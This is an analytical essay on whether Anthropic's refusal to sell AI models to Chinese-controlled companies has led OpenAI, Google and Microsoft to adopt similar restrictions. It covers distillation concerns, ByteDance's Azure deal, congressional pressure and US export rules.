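OpenAI defended its sales, telling the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." The Next Web reports that OpenAI does not serve mainland China directly but accepts some Chinese-owned customers in countries where it can monitor their use and act on abuse.

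A location rule also excludes people regardless of what they do. A florist in Shanghai can't use OpenAI's API, even for a harmless purpose. But OpenAI's position is consistent if its test is whether it can supervise the customer. A known company in Singapore has a contract, a billing address and something to lose, while a customer hiding behind a reseller has none of these. On this view, an ownership rule could make supervision harder if companies that would have bought openly turned to the grey market instead.

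Alibaba's case tests this reasoning. In June 2026, the month before the investigation appeared, OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and reported them to the American government. OpenAI could detect the suspected copying and stop it, which supports the case for supervision. But it acted only after the copying had allegedly begun, and by then the users may have collected many useful answers. Anthropic's ban did no better at keeping copiers out, given that the company accused operators linked to Alibaba of copying Claude on a large scale that same spring.

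Published accounts of the investigation don't show how much of Alibaba's use the suspension ended. The suspension targeted particular users, and OpenAI kept its policy of serving some Chinese-owned companies, so it was refusing access case by case rather than adopting a rule equivalent to Anthropic's.

Google relied on its terms of use. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reports that Google said its AI tools were available in markets including Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that forbid distillation, but conceded that sophisticated actors can get around geographical restrictions. Combs (2026) is headlined *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*.

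Google is right about geography, but a company willing to disguise its location would probably also break a promise not to distil. A ban on distillation also does not address Anthropic's main worry, which was that Chinese law could force a company to help the intelligence services. A company could give that help and still comply with all of Google's terms on copying.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wants a stricter rule. He argues that export controls remain the main tool for slowing China's progress in AI, and that Chinese companies should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever they log in from. Like Anthropic's rule, his proposal would restrict subsidiaries based on their parent company. It would bind every American seller but cover only the most advanced models, whereas Anthropic refuses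 to sell Chinese-controlled companies any of its models.

That last feature would prevent any American developer from taking customers another had refused, which removes the obvious commercial objection. McGuire's case still depends on whether access to American models speeds up Chinese development. Distillation would speed it up fairly directly, but a bank in Singapore that uses a model to answer customers' letters would contribute much less, even if its owner is in Beijing. Since the rule would bar both, developers would lose some sales for little benefit.

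### Microsoft and ByteDance

The sums reported for Microsoft are much larger. *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, mostly for OpenAI's models. Ant Group, Tencent and the Chinese delivery company Meituan were also significant buyers. Microsoft can set its own policy on China under its partnership with OpenAI.

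On November 18, The Information reported the talks about a further $500 million or so. The report doesn't specify whether that amount is yearly. Either way, the additional spending by one customer would exceed the $100 million to $300 million that an Anthropic executive gave as the cost of refusing every Chinese-controlled company. The figures come from different years, and ByteDance is an unusually large buyer, but the comparison suggests how much a competitor can earn by not matching the ban.

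OpenAI was unhappy about ByteDance's Azure deal. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) says OpenAI had complained to Microsoft in recent months that Chinese companies were distilling its models. An October report had said that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained new models on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Information did not accuse ByteDance of doing the same, but *TikTok owner nears $500 million deal for Microsoft servers* (Bangura, 2026) describes OpenAI's concern that the deal could make copying easier. Microsoft replied that it had found no evidence of distillation, according to DoNews' *字节跳动拟增购5亿美元Azure云服务引OpenAI不满* (2026). DoNews labels that item as machine-generated, so it is weak evidence for what Microsoft said.

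OpenAI itself sells to Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore, but it may object because it has to rely on Microsoft to watch traffic on Azure, while it can watch traffic on its own API. It might also have commercial reasons, since ByteDance's foreign offices could buy from OpenAI directly instead of through Azure.

The revenue OpenAI stood to lose could help show how seriously it takes the risk. In 2024, OpenAI received about a fifth of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models. If that share still applied and ByteDance spent the full $500 million on those models, OpenAI was objecting to a deal that would pay it about $100 million. But the terms may have changed, and if OpenAI no longer receives a share, it would lose no revenue by objecting.

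Within hours, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing on the talks. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that "Microsoft should not sell AI tools to ByteDance" (*Moolenaar*, 2026). He called it unacceptable for a company with crucial Pentagon contracts to supply a firm that he said works closely with the CCP.

A request for a briefing can't stop a sale, though it can embarrass a company. By early December, neither Microsoft nor ByteDance seems to have announced a completed deal or an end to the talks.

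### Anthropic's claim to be alone

In July, the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were still using Claude. Anthropic said at the time that it was the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including subsidiaries incorporated outside China (Free Press Journal).

The claim is fair if it means only Anthropic has a general rule against these customers. OpenAI and Google confirmed within days that they sell to such subsidiaries, and Microsoft sells to them in large volumes.

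The claim is a little too strong as worded, though. OpenAI also restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, in that it accepts only some of them and suspended users linked to Alibaba. The Information reported in November that OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies. That may largely describe OpenAI's location rule, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that OpenAI sells to any company with an office in Singapore.

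Anthropic's claim is harder to check against Amazon, Meta and xAI, whose positions are unclear. A competitor with its own ownership rule would have had good reason to correct Anthropic publicly, and none seems to have done so. This is only modest evidence for the claim, because these companies do not usually discuss their Chinese customers.

Anthropic's resale contracts have nevertheless extended its rule to other companies. Constantin reports that Microsoft offers Chinese customers models from OpenAI and several other developers, but not Claude. Some Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries obtained Claude through Azure anyway, although Microsoft was not supposed to sell it to them.

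This comparison is useful because Microsoft faces the same politicians, customers and risks whichever model it sells. It has at least partly applied Anthropic's ownership rule where its contract with Anthropic requires it, but Anthropic's example has not persuaded it to extend the rule to products where it is free to choose.

### The restrictions that did spread

Developers have converged much more on distillation than on ownership. In early April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they helped found, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University in Shanghai. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were well known for not getting along, so the shared interest must have been strong.

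The exchange might help explain why OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba the same month Anthropic made its accusation to Congress. Neither company has said so, and OpenAI could have found the activity on its own.

In September, three American agencies, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, alleged that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from leading American models since at least late 2024, Caixin Global (2026) reported. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

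China's Ministry of Commerce had already denied that Chinese companies distilled American models. Its statement, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, concerned American threats of investigations and sanctions after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. The ministry also argued that distillation is common in both countries. That is compatible with the denial, since a company can distil its own models or ones it has permission to use, but it would also be a useful fallback if someone disproved the denial.

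OpenAI tightened its rules that autumn, though it presents the change as a clarification. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers from using its models or their output to prepare training material for competing models. The ban covers people who do this for someone else, even if they never train the model themselves. A contractor in Singapore who collects answers for a laboratory in Beijing therefore breaks the rule as clearly as the laboratory would.

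The same policies require companies to get approval before giving others direct access to OpenAI's models. The main examples are model routers and gateways, which pass customers' requests to various developers' models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that approved operators must meet OpenAI's standards for safeguards and investigate suspected misuse. An app that only uses a model for its own features doesn't need this approval.

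This requirement partly resembles Anthropic's campaign against services that relay requests from China through accounts abroad. Because OpenAI adopted it afterwards, it comes closer to matching Anthropic's restrictions than anything OpenAI has done about ownership. The new policies contain no ownership test. Usage policies deal mainly with what customers do, so OpenAI could have put such a test in another document, but it has not publicly indicated that it has.

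The measures may be having some effect. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but had not done so by the 26th. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A single anonymous source can't establish how large the effect was, and a model this large, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, could easily run late for other reasons. Zhipu released a different model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

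These measures probably spread more easily because developers want the ordinary customers a rival turns away, but not the copiers. If Anthropic gets better at catching copiers and one of them switches from Claude to GPT, OpenAI earns a small payment but helps train a competitor, so it has more reason to tighten its own defences. If Anthropic instead bans a games studio that only wants help with its code, OpenAI gains a paying customer and has more reason to keep selling to such studios.

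### Whether costly restraint leads others to follow

One argument for accepting a loss like Anthropic's is that it can change the whole industry. When a developer turns away money for safety or security, politicians, employees and customers ask why its competitors have not done the same. If the competitors find that pressure worse than losing the sales, they adopt the same restrictions.

Anthropic announced its ban publicly, and its executives twice gave a rough estimate of its cost. Competitors could see this, but they could also see that some buyers were getting around the ban. A developer considering the same rule would have had to weigh a definite loss of revenue against a benefit that workarounds had already reduced.

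Rivals have also faced some pressure to restrict sales. A Financial Times investigation compared OpenAI's and Google's sales with Anthropic's refusal, and revived an argument in Washington about whether to restrict AI models in the same way as advanced chips. Anthropic's ban makes it harder for a competitor to claim that no company could reasonably be expected to refuse these customers.

But the political pressure doesn't appear to depend much on Anthropic's example. Moolenaar's statement about Microsoft doesn't mention Anthropic or its ban. He cited Microsoft's Pentagon contracts and the race between the United States and China, and he would presumably have objected to the ByteDance deal even if Anthropic had never restricted anyone's access.

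The Pentagon later blacklisted Anthropic over a different dispute, and this also gave competitors no reason to think that the US government rewards companies for giving up revenue to restrict access.

The main obstacle to rivals adopting the same restrictions has been the sales they would give up, and one developer's ban increases those sales. Suppose a competitor earns $200 million a year from Chinese-owned companies abroad. Anthropic then bans those companies, and they move $60 million of their annual spending to the competitor. At a gross margin of 50 percent, matching the ban would now cost the competitor $130 million a year in gross profit, up from $100 million.

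Matching Anthropic's restriction could cost OpenAI considerable revenue. If Chinese-controlled companies outside China account for 2 to 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue, the share implied by Anthropic's first estimate, OpenAI would lose $800 million to $2.4 billion a year at its recent annual pace of about $40 billion. This is probably too high, because OpenAI has earned a larger share of its revenue from individual subscribers than Anthropic has, and because it already refuses some of these companies. A quarter of that loss would still be $200 million to $600 million a year.

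Microsoft is a more telling case because it can easily afford to refuse ByteDance's $1 billion, which is well under 1 percent of its yearly revenue. Yet it was negotiating to sell ByteDance more, over the objections of the developer whose models it was selling. If the pressure to restrict sales were strong, a company of that size with valuable government contracts should be among the first to restrict them.

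OpenAI's interest in not being copied explains its dealings with Alibaba more simply than Anthropic's influence does. Defenders of the argument can reply that Anthropic may still have influenced competitors in ways that are hard to see. Without Anthropic's stricter standard, OpenAI might have admitted more Chinese-owned companies or watched them less closely.

### Too little time, or the wrong route

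Anthropic's ownership rule was only fifteen months old in early December 2026, and industries sometimes take years to change their practices. Large cloud contracts can also run for several years, so a company that had decided to stop selling to Chinese groups might wait for its existing contracts to expire.

This objection is weaker because developers can write such rules quickly. Anthropic's ban took effect the day the company announced it. OpenAI published its new usage policies on October 21 and began applying them 30 days later. Anthropic introduced identity checks a year after OpenAI did. Fifteen months is enough time for a developer that wants to adopt the same restrictions. Microsoft was also discussing an expansion, not waiting for a contract to expire.

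Rivals might still adopt Anthropic's rule later. If a Chinese-owned customer were proven to have used an American model to help China's military, every seller would immediately face more pressure, and rivals might choose Anthropic's rule because it is already written and tested. No such case has been reported, so this possibility is a reason to keep watching but not to expect rivals to follow soon.

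Another objection is that restrictions of this sort spread through law, so competitors' voluntary policies are the wrong place to look for them. Events in 2026 give this some support. In June, at the government's insistence, the fierce competitors OpenAI and Anthropic accepted similar limits on new models within about two weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026) called the vetting unprecedented.

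The closest legal parallel to Anthropic's ownership rule is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19. It uses licence requirements to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Earlier controls had mostly stopped these companies from importing the chips, but the companies could still rent them in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Like Anthropic's rule, the new rule depends on who is using the service and not only on where the machines are.

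In the week the rule came into force, it led banks to pause work on a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that wanted to buy chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia. Bankers at five lenders discussed pulling out. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

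However, the rule covers chips, not access to models. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore that can no longer rent a large cluster of Nvidia chips can still send requests to GPT. No American law adopted since July appears to prohibit this, despite the investigation, the agencies' report and the complaints from Congress.

If Congress or the Commerce Department did close it, Anthropic's example might have helped by showing that a seller can adopt an ownership test and still grow very quickly. Anthropic has also lobbied for broader export controls on AI software. But the government has restricted Chinese access to American chips since 2022, and it started without an AI developer's example.

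A law requiring these restrictions would also spread the cost to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which would all start losing revenue when it took effect. Anthropic would no longer be giving up revenue by choice, and it would be the only one of the four already used to operating without it.
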